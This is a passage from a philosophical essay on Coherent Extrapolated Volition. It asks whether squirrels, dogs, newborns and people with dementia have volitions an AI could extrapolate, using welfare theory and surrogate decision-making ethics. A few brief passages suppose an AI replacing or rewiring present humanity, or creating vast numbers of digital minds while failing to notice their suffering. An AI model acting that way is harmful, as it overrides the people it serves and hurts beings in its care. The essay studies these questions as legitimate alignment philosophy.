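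We give one copy of the squirrel sympathy. It imagines its neighbours going hungry and rejects its desire to chase them. We give another a love of consistency. Since it wants acorns more than anything, it approves of chasing them and regrets having once let an old rival stay. We give the last copy only a longer memory and more foresight, and it approves of chasing in years when acorns are scarce. All three copies began as the same squirrel, so they disagree only because of what we added.

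A similar problem can arise with people. Yudkowsky considers extrapolating their compassion but not their hatred, and asks where the judgment that compassion is the good one came from. People make that judgment themselves, so the extrapolation can include it as part of their wish to be better. But if we extrapolate a squirrel's friendliness and leave out its aggression, we are the ones judging friendliness to be better.

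Moret could reply that the squirrel does provide some direction, because he thinks every sentient being at least wants pleasant experiences and wants to avoid unpleasant ones. We could therefore treat an upgrade as a means, like a bowl of water, and ask which upgrade would lead to the life the squirrel likes most. This would rule out making it so thoughtful that it worried about hawks all day. But it wouldn't help us choose between the three copies if all were equally comfortable, and it might favour an upgrade that made the squirrel content with anything.

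He could also point out that people's wishes about what to become are incomplete. Ines doesn't know whether she would rather be a violinist, a teacher or a nurse, and anyone who extrapolates her has to decide which arguments to present to her model. So Ines and the squirrel may differ only in degree, but the difference is large, because her wishes rule out many possible upgrades and the squirrel's rule out very few.

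### Super-infants

We could instead give a mind more knowledge and power to pursue whatever it already cares about, without adding any direction. In 2004, Yudkowsky worried about doing this to infants. If an AI extrapolated each infant from that infant's mind alone, it might find the infant too simple, morally and socially, to want what adults would call a rescue. The result might be a "super-infant" with enormous abilities and an infant's concerns, instead of the adult the infant would have become.

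He doesn't claim to know that this would be wrong. A civilization in the distant future might accept super-infants and let them develop in their own way. Or it might define a range of acceptable starting minds and require all other minds to grow into that range first. For example, a six-year-old might have to become an eighteen-year-old before deciding what to be next.

But he thought that taking infants off the path to adulthood would mean following a philosophy to a disastrous conclusion. This danger gave him a reason to start by extrapolating humanity as a whole. If the AI treated each volition separately, it would consider nothing outside the infant unless the infant's own extrapolated volition called for it.

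A rule that infants must grow up before the model extrapolates their volition takes its direction from outside the infant's mind. The designer doesn't have to invent that direction, though, because genes and parents were already leading the infant towards adulthood. A squirrel also grows up, but the adult presumably reflects no more than the young squirrel did, so its development doesn't show what a reflective squirrel would be like.

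The nature of the species might provide a direction in some other way. Hauskeller (2018) argues in *Do Animals Have a Bad Life?* that even if some goods are objective, each kind of animal has its own set, which depends on its nature. He uses this to reject the claim that we owe it to animals to raise them to something like human status. If he is right, we shouldn't assume that making a squirrel more like a human improves it. But we can't infer much from this about what a squirrel should approve of once we have made it reflective, since squirrels don't naturally approve or disapprove of their desires.

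Wilcox also objects to judging an individual animal's desires by the nature of its species, because animals can want unusual things. He mentions a wild polar bear that regularly played with a sled dog, an animal that polar bears would normally eat.

### Animals with strange preferences

In his later account of CEV on Arbital, Yudkowsky gives three reasons not to include mammals. First, we might be wrong to include them, and if we would decide on reflection that they belong, extrapolating our volition would reveal this anyway. Second, extrapolated animals might have very strange preferences. In his example, they outvote the humans and choose a world where they become "God-Emperors" and rule over other animals that suffer. Third, some people don't care about animals, so it may be fair to expect those who do to use some of their own influence to protect them.

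He admits that the first two reasons would also justify the programmers extrapolating only themselves, since other people might want something terrible too. He suggests that mammals differ from other people because they aren't sponsoring the project and won't get angry about being left out. But very young children can't sponsor anything either, and CEV includes them, partly because it seems unfair to ignore the wishes of living people who have no power.

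Moret thinks ignoring animals is just as unfair. He compares CEV to extrapolating the volitions of only men, or of only the head of the company that builds the AI, and hoping that they turn out to care enough about everyone else.

He answers the worry about God-Emperors by pointing out that the AI would also extrapolate the volitions of the animals they ruled. The desire to escape intense suffering is probably the strongest a sentient being can have, so the victims' volitions would count heavily against the rulers'. He gives the same answer about predators. He admits that we have no idea what an extrapolated squirrel would want, but doesn't think this justifies leaving squirrels out.

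These are fairly good reasons to think that including animals would be safe. But they rely on the animals' desire not to suffer, a first-order desire that a squirrel has before anyone upgrades it. So does Moret's main reason for including animals, which is that an AI guided only by humans might permit suffering on an astronomical scale, for instance by spreading wildlife to other planets. To prevent this, the AI has to give weight to animals' aversion to pain. It doesn't have to work out what a squirrel would think of its own desires, which is the step that might produce the strange preferences.

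A strange preference could still be the squirrel's own. Fred might not recognise what he would want after years of education, but we don't deny that it's his volition for that reason. To judge whether the squirrel's preference is its own, we would have to find out where it came from. A wish to rule other animals might be the squirrel's defence of its oak on a larger scale, or we might have introduced it along with the concept of ruling.

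Moret isn't sure anyone should try to carry out his proposal. An AI that got it slightly wrong might create vast numbers of digital minds because it valued them, and then fail to notice that they were suffering. People who prefer ordinary CEV might also react in ways that leave animals worse off.

### Whether the upgraded squirrel is still the squirrel

Roman Yampolskiy objects that CEV would replace humanity with an enhanced version of itself. He argues that present humanity would find the enhanced version's values unacceptable, so the AI would have to replace or rewire the people who exist now. Moret answers that the AI would consult the improved models, not replace people with them. He finds it implausible that better-informed and more reasonable minds would want to kill everyone and start again, and thinks they might prefer not to enhance anyone.

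If they wanted to enhance real animals, he thinks the animals could survive it. He draws on Eze Paez and Pablo Magaña, who have argued on democratic grounds for raising animals' capacities. On one theory, an animal is a living organism and lasts as long as its metabolism continues, which a better memory needn't disrupt. On another, it is a psychological being and lasts as long as its mental life is continuous.

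An enhancement can preserve that continuity if it is gradual and adds to the animal's existing capacities without displacing them. The animal should also keep its memories and many of its basic desires and relationships. A person would also have to choose each step freely, and the changes would have to fit the person's idea of their own life. An animal can't meet these two conditions, so Paez and Magaña suggest requiring instead that the process not undermine the animal's control over its life, whether or not it can understand that this might happen.

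An upgraded squirrel could meet most of the conditions. It might still remember where it buried its nuts, still want them, and still run from hawks. But the sympathetic, consistent and far-sighted copies could all do this. So even if an upgrade preserves the squirrel's identity, we can't infer that the upgraded squirrel's wishes are what the original squirrel would want, because other upgrades would preserve its identity too.

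*The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* raises a further difficulty for people who hope to survive radical enhancement. They can say that identity is just the continuation of certain psychological or physical patterns, so a person can survive very large changes. But the paper, following Derek Parfit, holds that if identity is only this, survival doesn't matter in the way we normally think.

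Something similar may apply to the squirrel. If a loose connection is enough to make the squirrel and the upgraded model the same animal, it is less clear why the model's preferences should count as the squirrel's.

### Upgrades that an animal could refuse

Paez and Magaña's condition requires some idea of what control is for a being that can't endorse or reject its desires. In *A republic for all sentients*, Paez considers the more general question of whether freedom can benefit a being without free will. Wilcox's account of control is detailed enough to try out on the squirrel.

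He thinks that an animal typically has a sensation, forms a belief about whether the sensation is pleasant, and then forms a desire based on that belief. The animal influences this process through where it goes and what it puts up with. For example, an animal that bites into a sour fruit can spit it out and look for something else.

Brain surgery bypasses most of the process, while forced conditioning keeps it but takes away the animal's influence on it. In Wilcox's example, somebody painfully shocks a mother monkey whenever she approaches her infant, until she stops wanting to touch it. But he sees nothing wrong with teaching his dog to walk calmly by offering it biscuits, because the dog can refuse them.

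Upgrading a model doesn't change the real animal's desires, so it can't harm the animal in this way. But we could use the distinction to decide which of the model's new desires belong to the squirrel. We could give the model new abilities and opportunities, but any new desire would have to develop from experiences that the model could have walked away from. This standard excludes the sympathetic copy, since we inserted its sympathy. It would allow a copy that lived near other squirrels, was free to leave, and gradually came to care about them.

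Wilcox is stricter than this in one way, since he holds that inserting a desire undermines an animal's agency even if the animal already has beliefs and experiences that would have led to the desire. That seems right for operating on a real dog, but too strict for a prediction. We say that Fred wants box B without modelling every step by which he would learn where the diamond is. If we had good evidence that a squirrel would come to like company through experiences it could refuse, we could add that liking to the model directly.

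A bigger problem is that the standard leaves much of the choice to the designer. One designer might raise the model in a crowded wood with plenty of acorns, and another on a bare hillside with few. Neither designer forces anything on the squirrel, but the two models may end up with different attitudes to sharing. Also, no squirrel learns to reflect through ordinary experience, so we would have to insert that ability in any case.

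Accepting an experience is also different from accepting what it leads to. When the dog accepts a biscuit, it has no idea that it is becoming calmer. A squirrel that found reflection unpleasant might refuse every lesson, and we would be back to correcting its beliefs. If it found reflection pleasant, we could lead it almost anywhere in small, enjoyable steps. Wilcox calls his account a first sketch and says it can't yet explain what is bad about addiction in animals. This matters here because an animal could become addicted through a series of things it was free to refuse.

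### The squirrel's volition, a descendant's or the designer's

We checked that the antifreeze calculation depended on what the dog wanted by changing the dog's desires while keeping the facts the same. With an upgrade, we could also keep the squirrel the same and change the upgrade. We would apply several upgrades that seemed equally reasonable to models of squirrels with different desires, then ask every upgraded model the same question.

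| Does changing the squirrel change the answer? | Does changing the upgrade change the answer? | Whose volition the answer appears to be |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The squirrel's |
| Yes | Yes | A descendant's |
| No | Yes | The designer's |
| No | No | Nobody's in particular |

Some of the squirrels would have to be imaginary, because real ones presumably all dislike pain. The wish to escape from hawks would probably be the squirrel's own, because all three of our copies would have it and an imaginary squirrel that didn't mind being caught would not. The copies' opinions of chasing their neighbours would not pass this test, because those opinions changed with the upgrade.

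Nobody has a detailed enough model of a squirrel's mind to do this, but Dawkins's hens provide a simpler comparison. They came to prefer the outdoor run whether they had lived in cages or outside, which suggests that the preference was their own. If reflective models of a squirrel ended up with the same preferences after very different upgrades, we would have a reason to trust them too.

The designer's influence would be hardest to notice if we ran only one upgrade, or ran many and reported only one. Yudkowsky would call it gerrymandering if programmers tried one definition of volition after another until one suited them, and he would allow them about three tries. A squirrel's wishes rule out so few upgrades that a designer could easily find one that left the squirrel wanting only what was cheap to provide.

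Moret discusses a related danger, that an AI could create huge numbers of easily satisfied minds and then serve their wishes. He would prevent this by letting only existing beings decide, through their extrapolated volitions, which new ones to create. By analogy, the squirrel's existing desires should determine its upgrade, but they are mostly about nuts and hawks, so they give little basis for choosing one.

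An answer might also stay the same whatever we changed. Moret expects improved models to have better-justified ethical views, and thinks arguing about what they would prefer amounts to arguing about which views are most reasonable. If so, an upgraded squirrel and an upgraded Fred might agree about ethics because both were reasoning well. We might be wise to follow their advice, but it wouldn't depend on our having started from a squirrel.

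If the answer depended on both the squirrel and the upgrade, the upgraded squirrel would be more like a descendant of the original squirrel. A child's adult desires depend on both the child and the parents. A farmer can respect his granddaughter's decision to sell the farm without thinking that he wanted to sell it himself.

Modeling the descendant might even create a real being. Yudkowsky hopes to extrapolate people without creating new people inside the model, but he warns that a ban on sentient simulations could make the predictions less accurate, bias them, or prevent some of them. A model of a squirrel that thinks about its own life might be closer to a person than any actual squirrel is. Moret would include every being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, so he would presumably have to count such a model's wishes separately from the squirrel's.

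When people have to supply the direction, they can also take responsibility for it openly. Paez and Magaña (2026) adapt John Rawls's original position, a thought experiment for choosing fair principles, by adding a stage in which the participants act as trustees for animals and work out fair terms for living together. A trustee who thinks that squirrels should share the oak has to defend that opinion to the others. A designer who gives a squirrel sympathy and then reports that it wants to share has made the same judgment, but can present it as the squirrel's.

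## Infants and people with dementia as test cases

If extrapolation requires higher-order attitudes, then a newborn has no volition to extrapolate, and neither does a man with advanced Alzheimer's disease who no longer has any view of his own desires. Yet most people would want an account of what humanity wants to include both. Excluding squirrels is easier to defend, because few people have firm opinions about whether a squirrel has an extrapolated volition.

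Yudkowsky's 2004 worry about super-infants also covered people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease. He worried that their volitions might not contain what other people would want for them, but he didn't suggest that any of them lacked volitions.

The later version of CEV on Arbital extrapolates the volitions of everyone now alive, including very young children, and gives four reasons for including people who have no power. Ignoring living people's wishes just because they are powerless seems unfair. They will be present in the future the AI shapes. Their relatives might take offence if the AI left them out. And "everyone alive" is a simple boundary to agree on. None of these reasons refers to reflection. The first three apply about as well to a family's dog as to its baby, so only the fourth is a reason to include the baby but not the dog.

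A defender of the argument about wantons could accept all four reasons and still say that newborns have no volition, so the AI would consult them out of fairness but find nothing to extrapolate. That position is consistent, but Arbital's first reason would then make no sense for newborns, because they would have no wishes to ignore.

The defender could instead count the attitudes the newborn will have as an adult. But those attitudes depend on its upbringing. Some babies also die young, and some people have brain conditions that prevent them from ever reflecting on their desires. If a baby's volition came from its future attitudes, a baby with a fatal illness would have no volition, while a healthy baby who wanted the same things now would have one. I doubt many people would accept this.

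### Lin's argument from newborns

The philosophy of welfare offers a more precise argument about newborns. A theory of welfare explains what is good for someone in itself, rather than because of what it leads to. Lin (2017) argues in *Against Welfare Subjectivism* that we should test such theories on newborns, even if the theories were meant only for adults.

In *Sophisticated Theories of Welfare*, a shorter version of the argument, Lin calls a theory sophisticated if it implies that nothing can be basically good for a being that lacks fairly advanced mental capacities. One example is the theory that something is good for you only if you value it, which includes believing that it is good. Hedonism, the theory that only pleasure is basically good, is a simple theory. A newborn that is warm, fed and content is doing well, although it has no beliefs about what is good. So no sophisticated theory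 is true of newborns.

A supporter of the valuing theory can reply that it is true only of beings that can value things. Lin answers with the case of a newborn, Baby, whose pleasure always exceeds his pain by 10 units a day. On his third birthday Baby becomes able to value things, but for the next month he doesn't value anything. If hedonism is true of him until his birthday and the valuing theory is true of him afterwards, his welfare falls overnight from 10 to at most 0, even though the only change is that he has gained an ability he hasn't used. Lin finds this implausible and concludes that the correct theory for adults is simple too.

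Real children presumably acquire such abilities gradually, but that would only spread the fall over a longer period. A better objection is that a child who could value things would hardly go a month without valuing anything. But Lin's argument requires only that this be possible, and even a single afternoon without valuing anything would raise the problem.

We can construct a similar case about volition. Suppose someone accepts information-only idealization for small children but holds that, once a person can endorse desires, only endorsed desires count. A girl wants her blanket and looks for it in her cot, but it is in the wash. On Monday she can't yet endorse anything, so her volition is for the blanket in the wash. On Tuesday she can endorse desires but hasn't thought about this one, so her volition no longer includes the blanket, even though she wants it as much as before.

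This is a problem for anyone who combines the two approaches. It doesn't affect someone who thinks the girl had no volition on Monday either, because on that view she had no volition to lose. So Lin's reasoning makes it harder to soften the original argument about wantons by granting volitions to babies and dogs while keeping a stricter test for adults, but it doesn't refute the argument itself.

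### Letting the theory vary

Some philosophers think that different theories of welfare can be true of different beings. In *Human and Animal Well‐Being*, Donald Bruckner holds that satisfying a desire benefits a human only if that person can offer reasons for the desire, but he doesn't require this of animals. Newborns can't offer reasons for anything, so if we divided beings strictly by species, newborns could not benefit from getting what they want. It would be better to divide beings by capacity and group newborns with animals. But some of them will grow up and gain the capacity to offer reasons, and a different theory will then be true of them, which is the situation Lin describes.

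*Utilitarianism, Welfare, Children* defends variation more generally, arguing that a theory that fits young children is not false just because it fails to fit adults or animals. By demanding one theory for everyone, we may have overlooked the possibility that people fare well in different ways at different ages. This seems reasonable, and it explains why the theory that fits a child might change as the child grows. But it doesn't explain why that change should ever make a contented child worse off.

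Ishida (2024), in *Welfare Subjectivism, Sophistication, and Procedural Perfectionism*, presents the difficulty as a dilemma for theories on which a being's good depends on its attitudes. If any desire counts, such a theory gives weight to adults' rash desires. If only more refined attitudes count, such as considered satisfaction with one's life as a whole, newborns cannot fare well, because they can't consider their lives as a whole.

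Ishida's solution is to count the most sophisticated kind of attitude each being can have. For an adult this might be reflective satisfaction with life, and for a newborn it might be pleasure. The same rule applies to both, so the theory doesn't vary between them. Ishida's reason is that a good life consists partly in valuing things in the best way one can.

This rule still makes Baby's welfare fall on his birthday, and Ishida accepts that. In one example, Charlie has a profound cognitive impairment and enjoys a slice of cake, which is good for him. After an enhancement gives him the abilities of a typical adult, his welfare depends on things like his relationship and academic work, and the cake no longer contributes to it.

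Ishida admits that this may be too extreme and prefers a milder version, in which simpler attitudes still count, but for less. Suppose that each step down in sophistication halves an attitude's weight. Before his birthday, pleasure is Baby's most sophisticated attitude, so his 10 units count in full. Afterwards it is his second most sophisticated, so the same 10 units count for 5. The fall is smaller, but gaining an ability still makes him worse off.

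We could apply Ishida's rule to extrapolation by giving priority to the most sophisticated attitudes a being is capable of. A dog's first-order desires would then count, and so would the unwilling addict's wish to be free of his craving. But the indifferent addict can form second-order volitions and hasn't formed any. Under this rule his first-order desires would count for nothing, and he would have less of a volition than the dog. The rule works better if it gives priority to the most sophisticated attitudes a being actually has. The indifferent addict's desires would then count until he formed a view of them, and Baby's would still count after his birthday.

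### What is good for a newborn and what it wants

We could not derive a newborn's volition from even a perfect theory of welfare. Suppose a child could spend the afternoon playing with friends or watching television, and would be equally happy either way, both now and in the long run. *Utilitarianism, Welfare, Children* holds that playing would still be better for the child. Even if that is right, the child might still want to watch television after learning more about both options. In that case, a parent who turns the television off may be acting for the child's good but isn't carrying out the child's volition.

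Ishida makes a related distinction between what has value for a being and what has value from its point of view. Having a point of view, in this sense, takes a fair amount of mental sophistication, but something can be good for a being that has no point of view. A volition seems to lie between the two. Unlike welfare, it has to come from what the being wants, but the example of the dog at the wrong cupboard suggests that it doesn't require much sophistication.

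Newborns may not meet even that standard. According to Ishida, Lin gives some reasons to doubt that they have desires. Ishida thinks they can at least feel pleasure and attachment. A newborn might enjoy being warm without having wanted it beforehand, and cry from cold without wanting anything in particular. Information-only idealization can't begin if a being has neither desires nor expectations.

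If Lin is right about this, a newborn has nothing to extrapolate because it lacks first-order desires. It could hardly have second-order desires until it had first-order ones for them to be about. This explanation doesn't extend to dogs. A dog that scratches at a cupboard gives us far better evidence of a desire and a mistaken belief than a newborn does, so on psychology alone, we would have a stronger case for extrapolating the dog's volition. CEV includes the newborn and leaves out the dog, which is defensible on Arbital's grounds but not on the grounds that the newborn has more of a volition.

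We can still look after a newborn. We know it is better off warm and fed, and we can act on that without supposing it would choose warmth if it knew more.

### Earlier convictions and present wishes

Unlike newborns, most people with dementia once had views about their own desires, and it matters whether those views still count. Visak and Balcombe (2013), in *The Applicability of the Self-Fulfillment Account of Welfare to Nonhuman Animals*, show what happens if they don't. They discuss a theory on which a person's welfare depends on fulfilling several aspects of the self, including character and self-understanding. To apply it to babies and animals, they suggest leaving out any aspect that an individual lacks. They note that losing the potential for one of these kinds of fulfilment would then not in itself harm anyone, since we would stop counting it.

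We could apply only the clauses of CEV that a being's attitudes can support. That works well for a dog, but if a woman with dementia forgot what she had once wanted to become, those wishes would immediately stop counting as part of her volition.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin rejected this in his 1993 book *Life's Dominion*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains, he distinguished our experiential interests in having enjoyable experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones from our critical interests in the success of what we value. There is no point in satisfying a childhood wish to play with dolls if the adult would no longer enjoy it. But if a sailor cared about preserving his wooden boat, we can still preserve it for his sake after he dies.

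Suppose a woman who identifies strongly with her intellect writes that she doesn't want doctors to prolong her life if she develops dementia. She later develops it, forgets why she minded, and enjoys gardening and listening to music. Dworkin thought that critical interests come from a person's convictions about what makes their life good, and that someone who has lost a sense of their life as a whole can't form new ones. He concluded that the interests based on the woman's old convictions remain her most important ones and should govern her treatment, even though she can no longer care about them.

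If Dworkin is right, a person who has lost her higher-order attitudes can still have a volition based on the ones she used to have. The argument about wantons would then apply only to beings that have never reflected on their desires. These beings have no earlier convictions to consult, so Dworkin's theory leaves them only experiential interests.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser had objected to this kind of view in 1986. She argued that treatment decisions can affect only the patient's present and future, so they should serve the patient's current interests, which depend on the patient's present capacities. Privacy and dignity matter to most competent adults, but she called it "nonsense" to claim that they affect the well-being of many patients with severe mental impairment. Dresser also suggested that dementia might change someone so much that they become a different person, in which case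 the earlier wishes would be somebody else's.

Dworkin could answer the first point with the sailor's boat, since keeping the boat satisfies a past interest in the present. I find this more convincing for the boat than for the woman, because nobody has to suffer for the boat, whereas carrying out her old wishes would take away the gardening and the music. The moral philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, argues that a present interest in survival can outweigh a serious earlier interest in how one's life story ends, even if the patient no longer counts as a person. If she is right, an unreflective interest would sometimes outweigh the same individual's reflective one.

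Jaworska's best-known objection to Dworkin, made in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), is that many people with dementia can still generate critical interests. A patient in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may have no view of her life as a whole but still be convinced that helping others is good, or that her family matters. If her memory is too poor for her to work out how to act on these convictions, Dworkin concludes that she can no longer govern her own life. Jaworska thinks that a surrogate should help her to do so, by starting from her values and working out how to act on them.

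This is very close to what we did for Fred and his diamond. The patient is attached to her family, and her surrogate works out which nursing home would let her see them.

### Whether valuing is a higher-order attitude

Jaworska's patients would be a poor test if valuing just meant having second-order desires, because they would then meet the hierarchical requirement. *Remaining True to Ourselves* (Franklin-Hall 2024) describes Jaworska's 1999 account of valuing, on which someone who values a thing can say something about what makes it good and recognises that better reasons could in principle show this judgment to be mistaken. Whether they live up to the value typically affects their pride or shame.

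Most of what valuing involves concerns the world rather than one's own desires. A patient who believes that helping others is good, for example, has a belief about helping others. Franklin-Hall considers the alternative view that valuing something means having a higher-order desire to keep and act on a more immediate desire. He replies, much as Watson did to Frankfurt, that when people step back from a desire, they usually ask whether what they desire is a good thing to care about.

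However, Jaworska also says that we think it would be a mistake to lose our values. That thought is about one's own attitudes, so it is a higher-order attitude by the broad definition, although it is a belief and not a desire. A patient may not need to think it explicitly. It is probably enough that she would protest if told she might as well stop caring about her family. So Jaworska's 1999 standard is lower than Dworkin's, but it still seems to require a little reflection, and a dog or a newborn would presumably not meet it.

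Her later work lowers the standard further. Franklin-Hall reports that she came to think caring is enough. Caring about something, in this sense, means responding to it with strong, lasting and connected emotions that make it seem important. It is not a higher-order attitude, and it requires no judgment about what is good and no pride or shame. Dogs may well be capable of it, judging by their attachment to their owners. A newborn is a more doubtful case because its emotions may not yet have formed lasting patterns.

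Franklin-Hall thinks this goes slightly too far. In his view, a concern can have authority even if the person has never reflected on it, but it loses that authority if they consciously disown it, as when someone rejects the prejudices of their upbringing but can't get rid of them. His account resembles the veto rule for filtering desires. Hirsch (2023) seeks a middle position, arguing that some young children and some patients in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease are capable of "pre-forms" of autonomy, which express what is important to them and differ from mere desires.

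The philosopher Seana Shiffrin sets the least demanding standard. On the Stanford entry's reading, she holds that much of the point of autonomy is controlling one's own experience by making choices, and that this deserves protection in anyone who can choose and have preferences. If that is right, a patient who pushes away a spoon is exercising the ability that deserves protection, and a dog that turns away from its bowl seems to be exercising it too.

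### Values that disappear and come back

Dworkin and Jaworska disagree about where the threshold lies, but both give authority to a person's present outlook above it and to the earlier outlook below it. Franklin-Hall objects with the case of Ms. Bell, who has dementia and happily gives her neighbours heirlooms that she once thought it very important to keep in the family. Suppose that at 85 she no longer cares about keeping them but still cares about making people happy. On Jaworska's later account, her old wish doesn't count. By 88 she has stopped caring about anything, so we turn to her former values, and keeping the heirlooms in the family is in her interest again.

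Ms. Bell regains an interest by losing a capacity, which is much like the reverse of Lin's case, where Baby loses welfare by gaining one. Both problems arise because crossing a threshold changes the whole basis of assessment at once.

Franklin-Hall proposes considering each value separately. When people change their minds, we normally go by their new view, because they could tell us why they gave up the old one. If dementia has left Ms. Bell unable to understand why heirlooms mattered to her, she hasn't revised that value, and it still counts for something, as does her present pleasure in giving things away. Jaworska's example of Mr. O'Connor is harder. He was a deeply religious man who thought it unacceptable to refuse life-saving treatment. Alzheimer's disease wore away his beliefs, and now, grieving for his wife, he says that he is ready to die. Franklin-Hall would give his former convictions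 some weight, but they wouldn't necessarily settle the matter. By contrast, *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* argues that respect for a person's autonomy requires us to honour only the desires that belong to them now.

To weigh the two sets of values, Franklin-Hall imagines Ms. Bell as she was just before her illness. We show this earlier Ms. Bell her present life, let her sympathise with what her impaired self now enjoys, and ask what she would want if she were about to take that self's place. Franklin-Hall notes that the earlier Ms. Bell resembles Railton's ideal advisor.

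This extrapolation adds a capacity to reflect, as the upgraded squirrel example does, but it has a much firmer basis. We know roughly what Ms. Bell was like when she could reflect, so we don't have to invent the attitude she would reflect with. Nobody could do the same for a newborn or a dog, because neither was ever able to reflect. But the method is less neutral than it looks, since it gives the earlier Ms. Bell the final say about a life that the present one has to live. Franklin-Hall concedes this, but points out that only someone without the impairment can consider both points of view.

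### Three standards for deciding on someone's behalf

Doctors, families and courts often have to decide for people who can't decide for themselves. Under the substituted judgment standard, they try to reconstruct what the patient would want if able to decide. Under the best interests standard, they ask what would be good for the patient. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual legal view is to follow a written directive if there is one, otherwise to use substituted judgment, and to fall back on best interests if the patient has never been competent or nobody knows what they valued.

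The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recommended a third standard in its *General Comment No. 1* (2014), which interprets the right to equal recognition before the law. Under this standard, if nobody can determine an adult's will and preferences after significant efforts, the decision-maker should use the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of judging the person's best interests.

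| Standard | Someone who used to reflect | Someone who never reflected |
|---|---|---|
| Substituted judgment | Reconstructs a decision from earlier values | Has no earlier decisions to work from |
| Best interests | Serves as a fallback when earlier values are unknown | Looks to comfort, health and whatever the person cares about |
| Best interpretation | Can draw on both earlier and present wishes | Has to rely on what the person does and seems to like |

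Nadia, a hypothetical 30-year-old, has had a severe intellectual disability all her life and has never formed a view about her own desires. She loves dancing, but her knees hurt. One drug would take away the pain but leave her too drowsy to dance, while another would leave some of the pain but let her keep dancing.

Under substituted judgment, a surrogate tries to decide as Nadia would if she were competent. But a competent Nadia might be stoical or cautious, and we can't tell which from anything about the actual Nadia. The same problem arises when we ask what a squirrel would want if it could reflect. The usual legal view is therefore right that this standard should not be used for people who have never been competent.

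A narrow best interests test, based on what a reasonable person would want, might favour the drug that stops the pain. The Stanford entry warns against applying the test so narrowly. Some people who can't make medical decisions still have deep attachments and favourite activities, such as painting or dancing, and a surrogate can take their point of view into account. The entry says this idea "does not even coherently apply" to infants and people with more severe brain damage, because they lack even the starting points of decisions.

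This is the closest medical ethics comes to the claim that a wanton has nothing to extrapolate. But the entry doesn't say that a starting point has to be a second-order desire. Nadia's love of dancing seems to be a starting point, whatever she thinks of it. If a newborn has no starting points, that is probably because it has hardly any settled desires, first-order or second-order.

To reach a best interpretation of Nadia's will and preferences, her carers could give her each drug for a fortnight, if this was safe, and see what she did. If she got up to dance on most days despite the pain, and was listless and upset on the other drug, they could reasonably conclude that she would choose to dance. This is much like letting a hen try both the cage and the run. The carers would learn something real about what Nadia wants without assuming that she has reflected on it.

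The committee's standard has changed little since 2014. In January 2018 the UN issued a one-page correction to the General Comment that replaced one paragraph but didn't change the passage about best interpretation. Disability lawyers still disagree about what to do when someone's will is unclear or following it would put them in danger.

*Advance Directives* proposes replacing the conflict between autonomy and welfare with the single principle of finding out which wishes are authentic, in the sense that the person is not alienated from them. If being alienated from a wish means rejecting it on reflection, Nadia is not alienated from any of hers, so the principle might count them all as authentic or might not apply to her. Barzun (2023), in *Alzheimer's, Advance Directives, and Interpretive Authority*, defends enforcing directives in general. But when a directive is vague, he would allow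 the patient's proxy to reassess the patient's whole life, including what the patient's character since the onset of dementia adds to it.

Best interests and best interpretation can lead to different decisions for Nadia. Suppose the drug that lets her dance would also damage her liver in ten years. Her carers know she hates being ill, so they can include the illness when they work out what she would choose. But, as with the dog's toothache, they can't tell from anything she does now how much weight to give an illness ten years away. Whichever drug they choose, they will be judging what is good for her, and it would be more honest to say so than to present the choice as an interpretation of her will.
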